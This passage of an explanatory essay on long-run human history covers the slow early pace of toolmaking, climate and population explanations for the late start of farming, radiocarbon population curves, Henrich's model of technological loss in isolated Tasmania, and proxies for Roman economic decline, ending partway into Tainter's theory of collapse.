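Several dates in Key's review suggest a more gradual rise than the step counts do. People were systematically making bone tools by 1.5 million years ago. They were making barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago and certainly using fire by 780,000 years ago. By about 900,000 years ago, some southern African toolmakers were planning and standardising the large flakes they struck from a core. If even one of these flake-making sequences scored above seven steps, the departure from the baseline would begin 300,000 years earlier.

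The start of the curve is just as sensitive to single finds. *Searching for the earliest archaeological record* dates the first conclusive evidence of systematic flaking to about 2.6 million years ago, possibly earlier, while Key's figure is 2.9 million. Key also uses the ages of known sites to estimate statistically how long before the oldest one a technique began. With the Oldowan sites alone, he estimates that the Oldowan began 3.15 to 3.44 million years ago. When he adds Lomekwi 3, the estimated origin of deliberate flaking is 3.89 million years ago. Adding one site thus moves the beginning back by roughly half a million years and lengthens the early stasis, though finding one complicated tool from a million years ago would shorten it.

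Sharp stone flakes can be made by accident, so they do not prove deliberate toolmaking. In *Flake production*, Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025) observed capuchin monkeys in Brazil unintentionally producing flakes like those of early toolmakers while cracking nuts with stones. Most early deliberate tools have also probably vanished. Living primates make the great majority of their tools from wood, leaves and grass, which rarely last. In Key's review, the oldest known wooden spears and digging sticks date to at least 400,000 years ago, but earlier ones may not have survived.

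But decay cannot explain why the stone tools themselves were so simple, because stone lasts. Toolmaking also does not seem to have repeatedly died out and started again. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) searched the dated Oldowan sites of Africa for gaps long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge, and found none. Local losses could still go unnoticed in a series that covers a whole continent, and small groups may have had trouble preserving difficult skills.

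The slow progress in stone was therefore real, and a likely reason is that the toolmakers were not like us. Kremer's model assumes that each person has the same chance of a useful idea, but for most of this time the toolmakers were *Homo erectus* or earlier species. In Africa, fossils of *Homo erectus* disappear from about 900,000 years ago and species more like ours take their place. Toolmakers began preparing the striking edge of a core about 500,000 years ago, and Key suggests that earlier hands were not strong enough to do it. He also thinks that tool use favoured stronger hands, so biology and technology may have held each other back and then sped each other up.

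### The gap before settled life

Our species had the hands and brains for settled life long before it settled down. In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, the archaeologist Renfrew (2013) asks why this took so long and calls the delay the sapient paradox. *Homo sapiens* emerged in Africa around 200,000 years ago and spread beyond it around 60,000 years ago, but villages, towns and cities appeared only in about the last 11,000 years. Renfrew considers the early signs of a modern mind in Africa meagre, even the 70,000-year-old engraved ochre and shell beads from Blombos in South Africa. He sees few radical changes in behaviour before farming, apart from the later cave art of France and Spain.

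How long modern people took to start farming depends on when we think they became modern. The gap is about 190,000 years if we count from the origin of the species. Bownds (2009), in *sapient paradox*, reproduces an account that starts with a human population in Africa 70,000 to 100,000 years ago, which makes the gap well over 50,000 years. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, count only from when people clearly behaved as we do, which leaves about 30,000 years.

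Missing evidence is unlikely to explain even the shortest of these gaps. People who live mainly on seeds need grinding stones, which survive well, but these become common and varied only after about 15,000 years ago. Rising seas have covered the ice age coasts, so traces of an early attempt at farming could be under water, but we would have missed farming entirely only if it had never spread inland.

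### A climate unfit for farming

Richerson and colleagues argue that the climate made farming impossible until the last ice age ended, about 11,600 years ago. Greenland ice, which preserves temperature changes over little more than a decade, shows that warm and cold periods during the ice age often began and ended abruptly, with spikes of a decade or two in between. The sea temperature off California varied by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C since the ice age.

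Bad weather still destroys about 10% of a typical country's crops, and up to 40% in some Mexican states. Greenland's climate was more variable during the ice age than it is now. If the difference was as large in farming latitudes, droughts and floods that now come once a century might have come once a decade, and a farmer would have suffered crippling losses in most years. Stored grain can carry a village through a winter but not through several failed harvests. Foragers could gather whichever plant had done well that year, while anyone who specialised in one or two crops would soon have gone hungry.

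Plants also grew less during the ice age. The air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene, the warm period that followed. Leaves needed more pores to take in enough of the gas, so they lost more water in a climate that was already dry. Two models of ice-age vegetation put the carbon stored on land at 33% and 60% below Holocene levels, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Richerson and colleagues do not claim to know whether drought, low carbon dioxide or an unstable climate did the most harm.

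The best evidence that an unstable climate delayed farming comes from the Natufian people of the eastern Mediterranean. Around 14,500 years ago, as the climate improved, they settled in villages and lived partly on wild wheat and barley. When the cold returned about 12,900 years ago, they went back to mobile hunting and gathering. After the cold ended, their successors domesticated the same plants. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold period, so a shortage of it cannot explain why the Natufians gave up their villages.

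Earlier warm periods are the hardest cases for this explanation. Around 130,000 years ago, carbon dioxide levels were higher than in the early Holocene, and some records suggest that the climate stayed stable for about 10,000 years. People with modern skeletons may already have lived in Africa, but nobody farmed. Richerson and colleagues answer that these people did not yet behave like modern humans, and that other records show a less stable climate. They may well be right, in which case a good climate was necessary but not sufficient for farming, and climate can explain only the last part of Renfrew's gap.

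Once farming was possible, they think, competition made it compulsory in the long run. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, and larger groups tended to displace or absorb smaller ones. Hanson counts farming as a separate growth mode, but it began at different times in different regions, starting with the Near East. Farmers in northern China had an advanced system by 8,500 years ago. People in Mexico grew squash by 10,000 years ago but took another 4,000 years to begin building a full farming economy, and people in what is now the eastern United States began farming around 6,000 years ago. In California and Australia, hunting and gathering lasted until Europeans arrived.

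### Could it have been a coincidence?

Richerson and colleagues list seven well-understood centres where farming arose independently, each with its own plants and no farming neighbours at the time. If farming had been equally likely to start at any moment in the last 40,000 years, the chance of all seven starts falling in the last 12,000 would be about 1 in 4,600. However, three of the centres are in the Americas, which people reached only late in the ice age, so climate isn't needed to explain their late start. For the four in Asia and Africa, the chance is about 1 in 120. That still points to a common cause, but two of the four are in China and may not be fully independent.

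Mark Cohen proposed in 1977 that the common cause was population. As people slowly filled the world, he argued, hunger drove them to work harder for their food and eventually to plant it. Richerson and colleagues reply that people multiply far too quickly for this. They use the logistic equation,

growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

where N is the population, K is the number the land can support and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. With r at a cautious 1% a year, a population at 1% of the limit reaches 99% of it in about 920 years. Ten thousand people could fill the whole Old World, at one person per square kilometre, in about 1,400 years. Foragers would therefore have felt the pressure again and again during the ice age, and it did not lead them to farm.

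Population growth may still have helped start farming in particular places. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* argues that it did in the area around seven sites with the region's earliest domesticated plants, using radiocarbon dates to look for periods of rapid growth. Population growth could have triggered farming there thousands of years after the ice age, even if the climate had earlier prevented farming everywhere.

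Robert Braidwood, who excavated early farming villages in the Near East after the Second World War, thought that people simply needed time to get to know their plants. Richerson and colleagues object that modern humans made no significant progress towards farming in 30,000 years, and then in the fastest case went from casual gathering to a farming village in about 4,000. This objection is weaker than it looks, because if knowledge builds on knowledge, as in any model of accelerating growth, we should expect a long period of slow progress followed by a quick finish. We should also expect farming to start at similar dates in different places. Foragers at Ohalo II, by the Sea of Galilee, were already eating a good deal of plant food during the ice age. The Natufian relapse is much harder to reconcile with Braidwood's account, since the Natufians had the knowledge and stopped using it when the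 climate worsened.

### Turning radiocarbon dates into people

If population always rose quickly to the limit, its growth over thousands of years shows how fast that limit was rising, and so how fast people were finding better ways to feed themselves. Archaeologists now try to measure that growth without relying on the guesses behind the old population totals.

Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays after they die. Laboratories measure how much is left in a piece of charcoal or bone. Because the amount in the atmosphere has varied, they use a calibration curve to convert the result into a range of possible calendar dates, with a probability for each. Adding up these probabilities for thousands of samples produces a curve that rises where dates are plentiful. *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP* credits John Rick with introducing the reasoning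 in 1987 that more people leave more sites, and more sites yield more dates. The summed curve therefore shows relative changes in population but not the number of people.

Zahid and colleagues built such a curve from 7,900 dates in Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, it rose by 0.041% ± 0.003% a year, so the population doubled about every 1,700 years. European populations that were farming or turning to farming grew at about the same rate. Zahid and colleagues conclude that farming did not speed up long-run growth, and that the global climate or human biology set the pace everywhere. Robert Bettinger, one of the three proponents of the climate explanation, welcomed the result in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists* (2016).

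Old samples are more likely to have rotted or washed away, so a raw count exaggerates growth. The correction that Zahid and colleagues use implies that a constant population would leave 2.4 times as many samples from 6,000 years ago as from 13,000 years ago. Without it, their estimated growth rate would be about 0.053%, which is not very different. The calibration curve can also distort the record on shorter timescales. Zahid and colleagues drew 1,000 artificial sets of dates from a smooth exponential and found that calibration alone could produce several of the spikes in their data, though not all of the fluctuations.

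What archaeologists choose to dig can matter more. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, a study of dates from around the world, found many from southern Asia between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago and none before or after, presumably because researchers had concentrated on that period. Many dates from a single site can also make a population look larger than it was. To prevent this, *Late Glacial and Early Holocene human demographic responses*, on Atlantic Iberia, keeps one randomly chosen date for each 30-year phase of a site. After this thinning, and an earlier screening for imprecise or doubtful dates, 284 of the 371 original dates remain. Thinning does not correct for the size of settlements. If a farming village and a foragers' camp each supply one date, the method counts them equally and understates the farming population.

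Zahid and colleagues also fitted their exponential only to the years when the curve was clearly rising. In Wyoming and Colorado it levelled off after 6,000 years ago and then fell, although a series for North America as a whole shows no decline. Zahid and colleagues found further support in world population estimates that don't use radiocarbon dates. But such estimates often began as assumptions about steady growth, as Guinnane showed, so their agreement adds little.

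*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. A growing population has many children, so its cemeteries contain many young skeletons. The share of young skeletons in European cemeteries rose after farming arrived, and radiocarbon dates also showed faster growth. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds that population growth in Kyushu, Japan, changed considerably about a century after the first evidence of rice farming there.

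Both findings can be true because they cover different lengths of time. Suppose a farming population grows by 1% a year for 200 years and then not at all for 4,800. It grows more than sevenfold in the first 200 years, yet its average growth over the full 5,000 years is only 0.04% a year. Zahid and colleagues estimate that foragers needed 4.11 births per woman to grow at that rate, and that 4.15 would have doubled the rate. If farming added as many as two births per woman, as some researchers believe, deaths must soon have risen by almost as much. *The long-term expansion and recession of human populations* (2024) describes a similar pattern, in which new ways of producing food drive population growth for thousands of years and then stop doing so, sometimes leaving the population vulnerable to a large decline.

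The equal growth rates imply that population growth sped up among foragers. Even if only 1,000 people had been alive a million years ago, growth to four million by the end of the ice age would average 0.0008% a year, about a fiftieth of the rate in Wyoming and Colorado. Radiocarbon dating does not reach back far enough to show when the rate changed, and genetic studies disagree about how farming affected it. A more stable climate would have helped foragers as well as farmers, so it is the best candidate to explain both the rise in growth and the timing of farming. The earlier lack of change in stone tools probably had more to do with the toolmakers' hands and brains than with climate. If an unstable climate did delay farming, no one could have predicted from earlier population growth when that outside constraint would end.

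## Tasmania and the loss of techniques in small populations

People first reached Tasmania on foot about 34,000 years ago, across a land bridge from Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the warming that made farming possible also raised the seas, which covered the bridge. The strait is now about 200 kilometres wide, and Tasmanians had no known contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians lost much of their technology during those ten thousand years of isolation, whereas any of the usual growth curves would predict improvement, if only very slow.

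### What the Tasmanians stopped making

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) estimates that the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items at European contact. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. He writes that Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" bone tools, warm clothing, fishhooks, nets, traps, barbed spears, tools with handles, spear-throwers and boomerangs.

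Only items that Tasmanians once had and later lost can show that technology went backwards, and the evidence for these varies a lot. The evidence is strongest for bone tools, which Tasmanians were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanish from the record about 3,500 years ago. Warm clothing is inferred less directly, from the cold that people survived during the ice age and from wear on bone tools that they may have used to make clothes.

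Fish bones disappear from the Tasmanian archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans reported that Tasmanians refused fish in disgust. The archaeologist Everett Bassett argues that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the later layers, after fish bones disappear. Kremer, citing the writer Jared Diamond, adds fire-making to the missing techniques, but Henrich does not list it.

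In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues accept only the loss of bone points as certain. They say the Tasmanians had woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, whereas Henrich calls the canoes crude.

These claims have an ugly history. Europeans once regarded the Tasmanians as primitive and degenerate, and in 1977 the archaeologist Rhys Jones, whose excavations supplied much of the evidence, wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects that idea, and his model assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. Vaesen and colleagues point out that Tasmanians also passed on much knowledge that is not measured by counting tools, through songs, dances and stories. Tasmanian Aboriginal people survived colonisation and live today, although Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*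 describes the "abrupt destruction" of Tasmanian society by the modern world.

### How a small group could lose a skill

In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, because a learner sees what an expert does but has to guess at some of the technique. A few turn out better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. Whether the group improves depends on whether its best member is far enough above the average to make up for what the copiers lose:

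average change in skill per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people whose skill learners can compare. α is how far the most common copy falls short of the expert (it has nothing to do with the exponent in the earlier formula for output), and β measures how much copies vary. The logarithm appears because the best of a larger group is better, but with diminishing returns. The constant 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve, called a Gumbel distribution, that Henrich uses for the copies. Setting the change to zero gives the critical population:

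N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose we score the quality of a barbed spear in points, with α at 8 and β at 1. The average copy is then 7.4 points worse than the expert's spear, and only about one copy in 3,000 is better. Among 4,000 makers, the best copy is typically 8.3 points above the average, which makes it 0.9 points better than the expert's spear. Among 800 makers, the best copy is typically only 6.7 points above the average, which makes it 0.7 points worse than the expert's. This loss repeats in every generation until people give up the barbed spear for something easier to make.

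| Skill | Critical population | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy (α = 8) | about 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Easier to copy (α = 6) | about 230 | +2.9 | +1.3 |

The 800 is Henrich's estimate for Tasmania. He starts from about 4,000 people at European contact, then leaves out children, older people who were unlikely to take up anything new, and whichever sex did not practise the craft. The values of α and β are only illustrative. Henrich did not measure them for any real tool, so nobody can use the formula to predict which tools 800 people could keep. He hoped that experimental archaeologists would measure them.

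Henrich's model can explain two facts that chance alone cannot easily explain. Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer while bone tools declined, as we would expect if stoneworking was easier to pass on, and the lost techniques did not come back for more than three thousand years. If Tasmanians had lost bone tools only because their few makers happened to die without pupils, someone should eventually have reinvented them, and the technique should have spread. In the model, people may reinvent a skill many times, but it decays each time because the group is too small to maintain it.

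Vaesen and colleagues object that bone points were easy to make. Tasmanians broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface, which takes less skill than weaving a basket or building a canoe. If losses begin with the hardest skills, the points should have outlasted the baskets. This is a serious problem for Henrich's account, but perhaps not a fatal one, because he describes a slow decline in the variety and quality of bone tools over thousands of years, and the finer tools may have taken more skill than the points. But if bone points are the only certain loss, Tasmania provides very little evidence that complex techniques in particular need a large population.

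### Did Tasmanians simply not need the tools?

Some archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians made sensible choices. Seals and seabirds may have been a better source of food than fish, and grease and ochre on the skin may have protected people from cold, wet weather better than clothes.

In reply, Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. These groups lived ten degrees further south than the southern Tasmanians, in a similarly cold, windy maritime climate, and also ate seals, birds and shellfish. They used bows, nets, harpoons and sewn skins, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. Henrich also points to the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two tropical islands off northern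 Australia who had little contact with the mainland. In a survey of 23 foraging groups, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest food-getting tools.

The comparison makes it unlikely that climate explains the whole pattern, but Tasmanians may still have had good reasons for giving up a particular tool. It is also better evidence about why their toolkit was small than about whether it had shrunk.

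### Comparing islands and continents

Kremer used the same rising seas as a natural experiment. If population and ideas feed each other's growth, as Kremer argued, then among regions that lose contact, the one with the most land, and so the most people, should progress fastest. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. If technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24. Adding the even smaller Flinders Island, whose inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, reduces the chance to 1 in 120.

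He also set the one unknown constant in his model to match the Old World's population density, then calculated the density of the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model gets the order of magnitude right for Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is more than six times too low. Its figure for Tasmania is almost the same as the density Kremer assumed for 10,000 BCE, which implies almost no progress there. The basic model cannot produce a loss of techniques, because it assumes that nobody forgets anything. The odds of 1 in 24 are also weaker evidence than they seem, since larger regions have more climates and more wild plants and animals to domesticate,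 which would produce the same ranking.

Islands with similar resources make a better comparison. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the kinds of fishing tools used by ten Pacific island populations around the time of early European contact, and the parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley explained that a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. The number of kinds ranged from 13 to 71, with the most in Hawaii, which had about 275,000 people.

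Ten cases are a small sample, and good tools may have caused large populations rather than the reverse. In a Malthusian economy, better fishing tools feed more people, so we would expect islands with good tools to have large populations even if population had no effect on invention.

Studies of other societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) examined 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in their complexity. Among North American foragers, however, the risk of running out of food predicted toolkits better than population did, according to research summarised in *Tool use as adaptation*.

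By 2016, Vaesen and colleagues had found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Two of them, both on groups that produced food, supported population size as the explanation, and the other six did not. Even those two results may have another cause, because larger societies have more specialists, who get better through practice. Mark Collard worked on several of the eight studies, including some that favoured population size. *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) extended the criticism to population-based explanations of much older changes in stone tools.

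Two Inuit groups in Greenland, described by Dwight Read in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), may be the most awkward cases for Henrich's argument. Both made complex implements, although each had only a few hundred people to learn from. Read found that the complexity of foragers' tools depended on a combination of risk and how often people moved camp.

Defenders of the population effect reply that population size should count everyone in contact, not just the members of a named group. Kline and Boyd argue that the earlier studies of continental peoples did not test the theory because they had no data on contact. A band of 300 that regularly meets its neighbours may be learning from thousands. The reply is fair and may explain why the effect shows up on islands and not among continental foragers. But until someone measures contact among those foragers, defenders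 can also use it to dismiss most of the evidence against the theory.

### Whom people copy

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people copy the most skilled person. Several studies of small-scale societies have found that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people learned only from their parents, or where everyone copied the most common behaviour, group size had no effect on skill.

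Henrich had already considered learning from parents in his 2004 work. If a share p of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, his formula multiplies the rate of change by p but leaves the critical population, N*, unchanged. This assumes that children copy their parents without any loss on average. If copying a parent loses as much skill as copying an expert, the critical population rises, but to no more than about N*/p. If half of the learners copy the best person, for example, the group needs at most about twice as many people. Henrich's conclusion therefore still holds when there is a good deal of learning from parents, as long as some learners seek out experts. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), Krist Vaesen also concluded that the model "largely withstands" more conservative assumptions, though he and his colleagues judged it more harshly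 four years later.

Experimenters have tested this in the laboratory. Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets over 15 rounds, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* (2013). Groups of 8 and 16 made the best tools. Andersson and Read reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that the larger groups had done worse.

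A later paper, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay and colleagues, 2019), reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after studying those of one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over the generations only when people studied the planes of one earlier participant, and people working alone improved about as much. Fay and colleagues suspect that people could not keep several designs in mind at once. None of these experiments closely resembles a years-long apprenticeship among hundreds of people, but they show that access to more experts does not help learners who cannot make use of them.

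### Numbers and connections

Recent models put more weight on contact between groups. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) assumes that people can invent new tools by combining old ones. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of tools, so a connected population ends up with far more tools than one split into two separate halves. Even rare migration can set off a burst of invention by bringing different groups' tools together. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) still describes the effect of population size as highly debated and notes that it may be stronger in food-producing societies than among foragers.

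If Henrich is right about Tasmania, people can lose techniques without a war, a plague or the fall of a state. The sea flooded about half of the land, but his model predicts losses even if no one had died, because learners could no longer copy anyone on the mainland. Something similar may have happened in the Pacific. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who reported in 1912 that people in the isolated Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, had lost the seagoing canoes in which their ancestors must have arrived, though they had the wood to build them. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had also stopped making canoes but had begun to relearn the craft by the mid-nineteenth century.

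Kremer noted that if his model included forgetting, technology could stand still or decline in a small enough population, and the population could even die out, as perhaps happened on Flinders Island. He thought this mattered little for the world as a whole. That seems right as long as most people remain in contact, because the number who can learn from one another is then far above any plausible threshold for such losses. But a rising curve for world technology can hide losses in places cut off from the rest of the world.

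## Rome: growth, decline and theories of cycles

Unlike Tasmania, the Roman Empire was large enough to affect world totals, since at its height it ruled between a fifth and a third of all people alive. At the usual preindustrial rate of 0.04 to 0.06% a year, its population should have grown by between a quarter and two-fifths from 150 to 750 CE. Most of the evidence from western Europe instead suggests a long population decline.

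Historians disagree about whether "decline" is the right word for what happened to Rome. Many prefer "transformation", partly because Peter Brown showed how lively late Roman culture remained. *Gibbon Was Right* (Jongman, 2007) defends the eighteenth-century historian Edward Gibbon's view that Rome declined, at least for the economy. Nobody has output statistics that could settle the matter, so both sides rely on proxies, which are measurable traces of unrecorded activity.

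### Lead in the ice

Romans got much of their silver from lead ore. At Rio Tinto in Spain, workers smelted the ore at about 1,200°C for some ten hours. Some of the lead escaped into the air, and the wind carried a little of it to Greenland, where it settled on the snow. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reports continuous lead measurements from 423 metres of melted ice core, with about twelve distinct readings for each year of the Roman period. The researchers dated the ice to within a year or two by counting annual layers, then subtracted the lead that came from dust and volcanoes.

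Lead pollution began to rise around 1000 BCE, as the Phoenicians expanded into the western Mediterranean. It fell during the wars of the late Roman Republic, rose steeply from 17 BCE and stayed at nearly four times the late Republican level until the 160s CE. Then the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, reached the empire, and lead pollution fell abruptly. It reached its lowest levels since 900 BCE during the political crisis of 235 to 284 and did not make a major recovery until around 750.

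McConnell and colleagues measured the ice continuously and found that Rome smelted more silver under the emperors than under the Republic. Earlier researchers had concluded the opposite from 18 ice samples spread over 1,900 years, each covering two years of snow.

They took the fourfold rise as a sign of substantial economic growth, but part of it probably came from the location of the mines. In their wind model, smoke from northern Spain was two to three times as likely to reach the ice as smoke from the older mines in the south, and smoke from the Sauerland, east of the Rhine, was up to five times as likely. Rome began mining in both regions under Augustus, the first emperor. Moving the same furnaces from southern Spain to the Sauerland could therefore have raised lead in Greenland fivefold without producing any more silver. The rise is also measured from a wartime low in the late Republic,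 which makes growth under the empire look larger.

Silver production is an imperfect guide to economic output. In 64 CE the Roman mint reduced the silver in its main coin, the denarius, and switched from newly mined metal to recycled coins. Lead pollution dropped sharply, but people could keep trading with old silver without any new smelting. By the third century the coin contained under 4% silver, and Rome then moved to a currency of gold and copper alloys, which needed little new silver. Some of the five centuries of low lead pollution may therefore reflect changes in coinage rather than lower economic output. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* raises the same problem of recycled metal for much earlier periods.

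The total amount of pollution is also uncertain, much more so than the timing of its rises and falls. McConnell and colleagues first estimated that Rio Tinto would have had to emit 1,100 tonnes of lead a year to account for the lead in the ice. In *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline* (2025), McConnell, Chellman and colleagues used two more ice cores and a newer wind model, and revised the estimate to about 4,200 tonnes a year, or 3,000 if the emissions came from mines across the empire.

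Peat bogs provide a partly independent check. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) compares the lead in 19 European peat records with about 7,000 ore samples. Its index counts how many ores match each peat sample's mix of lead isotopes (atoms of lead with different masses). The index averages 122 for 50 BCE to 250 CE, 63 for 250 to 500 and 42 for 500 to 1000, then rises to 91 in the High Middle Ages and 130 in the Late Middle Ages. This confirms the order of events but not the size of the fall, because the index measures resemblance to ores, not tonnes of lead. The peat also points to mines in France, Germany and Britain more than to those in southern Spain, which archaeologists regard as the main Roman source. Researchers still disagree about whether such records reflect smelting across the continent or mostly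 activity at the nearest mines.

### Ships, barrels and a box of gears

The archaeologist A. J. Parker catalogued 1,189 Mediterranean shipwrecks from before 1500, and historians treated his graph, which peaks in the first century BCE, as a record of ancient trade. *Developments in Mediterranean shipping and maritime trade* (Wilson 2011) showed that the peak depended on how Parker had plotted ships with vague dates. Parker placed each wreck at the midpoint of its possible date range, so he counted 76 ships known only to be "Roman", meaning 150 BCE to 400 CE, in the second century CE. When Wilson spread each wreck evenly over the years in which it might have sunk, the peak moved to the first century CE.

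In a larger set of 1,646 wrecks, the second and third centuries each have less than a third as many as the first. The number then falls by more than half between the fourth century and the fifth, and very few wrecks date from 700 to 1000. The first drop happened before 150, so the Antonine plague cannot have caused it.

Archaeologists see no such drop on land. North African potters began exporting red tableware in quantity around 90 CE, and it later reached the whole Mediterranean. Rome was also investing heavily in its harbour at Portus. Wilson suspects that the wreck graph mostly shows changes in packaging. A ship's timbers rot unless something covers them, so divers find ships by their mounds of stone or amphorae, the clay jars used for wine and oil. Ships carrying grain, cloth, slaves or wooden barrels leave little trace, and barrels gradually replaced amphorae in the western Mediterranean.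 Divers have also searched very little of the North African coast.

The 87 wrecks that carried stone peak in the third century, about two hundred years after the peak in the main graph. But even they reflect changing risks, since ships were then carrying coloured marble from the east through dangerous waters off Sicily. The Oxford Roman Economy Project's *Shipwrecks Database* lists about 600 wrecks found since 1992. It dates nearly all wrecks by their cargo, so changing fashions in jars affect the dates as well as the numbers. A decline in western trade is much better established for the sixth and seventh centuries, when pottery imports also shrank on land.

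In 1900 sponge divers found a ship off the Greek island of Antikythera that had sunk in the 60s BCE. Among its statues and jars was a corroded lump of bronze containing at least 30 gears. Turning a handle on this device, the Antikythera mechanism, moved pointers that showed the positions of the sun and moon and the dates of possible eclipses. Its makers knew that the moon goes round the zodiac 254 times in 19 years, so they built that ratio from three pairs of wheels:

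64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19

Another pair, joined by a pin sliding in a slot, made the moon's pointer speed up and slow down as the real moon does.

Before this find, historians had only written evidence of such machines, including Cicero's account of a model of the heavens built by Archimedes. The next surviving geared device is a far simpler Byzantine sundial made around 500 CE. No surviving machine matches the mechanism's complexity until the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe. If the ship carrying the mechanism had not sunk, a graph of surviving gearwork would start near zero and rise in the Middle Ages.

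The mechanism shows that Greeks could build a geared calculator in the first century BCE. It is too sophisticated to have been a first attempt, but none of its predecessors survive, presumably because people melted down old bronze. Later devices could also have been melted down, so we cannot tell when the technique died out. Craftsmen may have lost it soon after the ship sank, or gone on making such devices for centuries.

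### Marble, timber and bones

According to Wilson, cities imported a great deal of marble for architecture from the first century BCE to the early third century CE. The next usable series on building comes from tree rings, which date the felling of timber. McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2019) note in *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production* that fellings of building timber in Germany and France reached a short-lived peak soon after lead pollution surged in the late eighth century. Because the two measures are so different, their rise at about the same time makes a real recovery under Charlemagne's dynasty more likely.

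*Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019) combines measurements of several long bones, from skeletal data on some 10,000 people, into one score for each half-century. A person's height depends partly on food and disease in childhood, so short bones suggest a hard early life. The paper reports that the score fell during the last two centuries BCE and began to improve, slowly at first, from the second century CE. The score moved in the opposite direction to population, as a Malthusian would expect, but also to wages and diets, which is much harder to explain. Crowded towns and long-distance trade may have spread enough disease to outweigh better food.

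Mining may also have harmed people by polluting the air with lead. Using modern studies of children exposed to lead, McConnell and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this pollution lowered intelligence across the empire by 2.5 to 3 IQ points. Health did not clearly improve everywhere after the Roman period. *Sex Differences in Frailty in Milan Over the Last 2000 Years* finds slightly higher frailty scores in early medieval skeletons than in Roman ones, but the difference is not statistically significant.

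Total output, income per person and health may therefore have peaked in different centuries. A historian can reasonably say that Rome declined after 165 if the measure is output, or that life slowly improved if it is health.

### How a state might bring about its own fall

Plague and invasion are accidents. Cyclical theories hold that successful states become easier for accidents to destroy, or that they break down without any.

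In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as officials, soldiers, laws and specialised jobs. Each addition takes resources to maintain. The first ones bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less for the same resources. When the benefits of extra complexity no longer justify the resources it uses, the society has no reserve left for emergencies, and some of its people do better by withdrawing support. Tainter defined collapse as a rapid loss of complexity and argued that it can be a sensible way to save resources.

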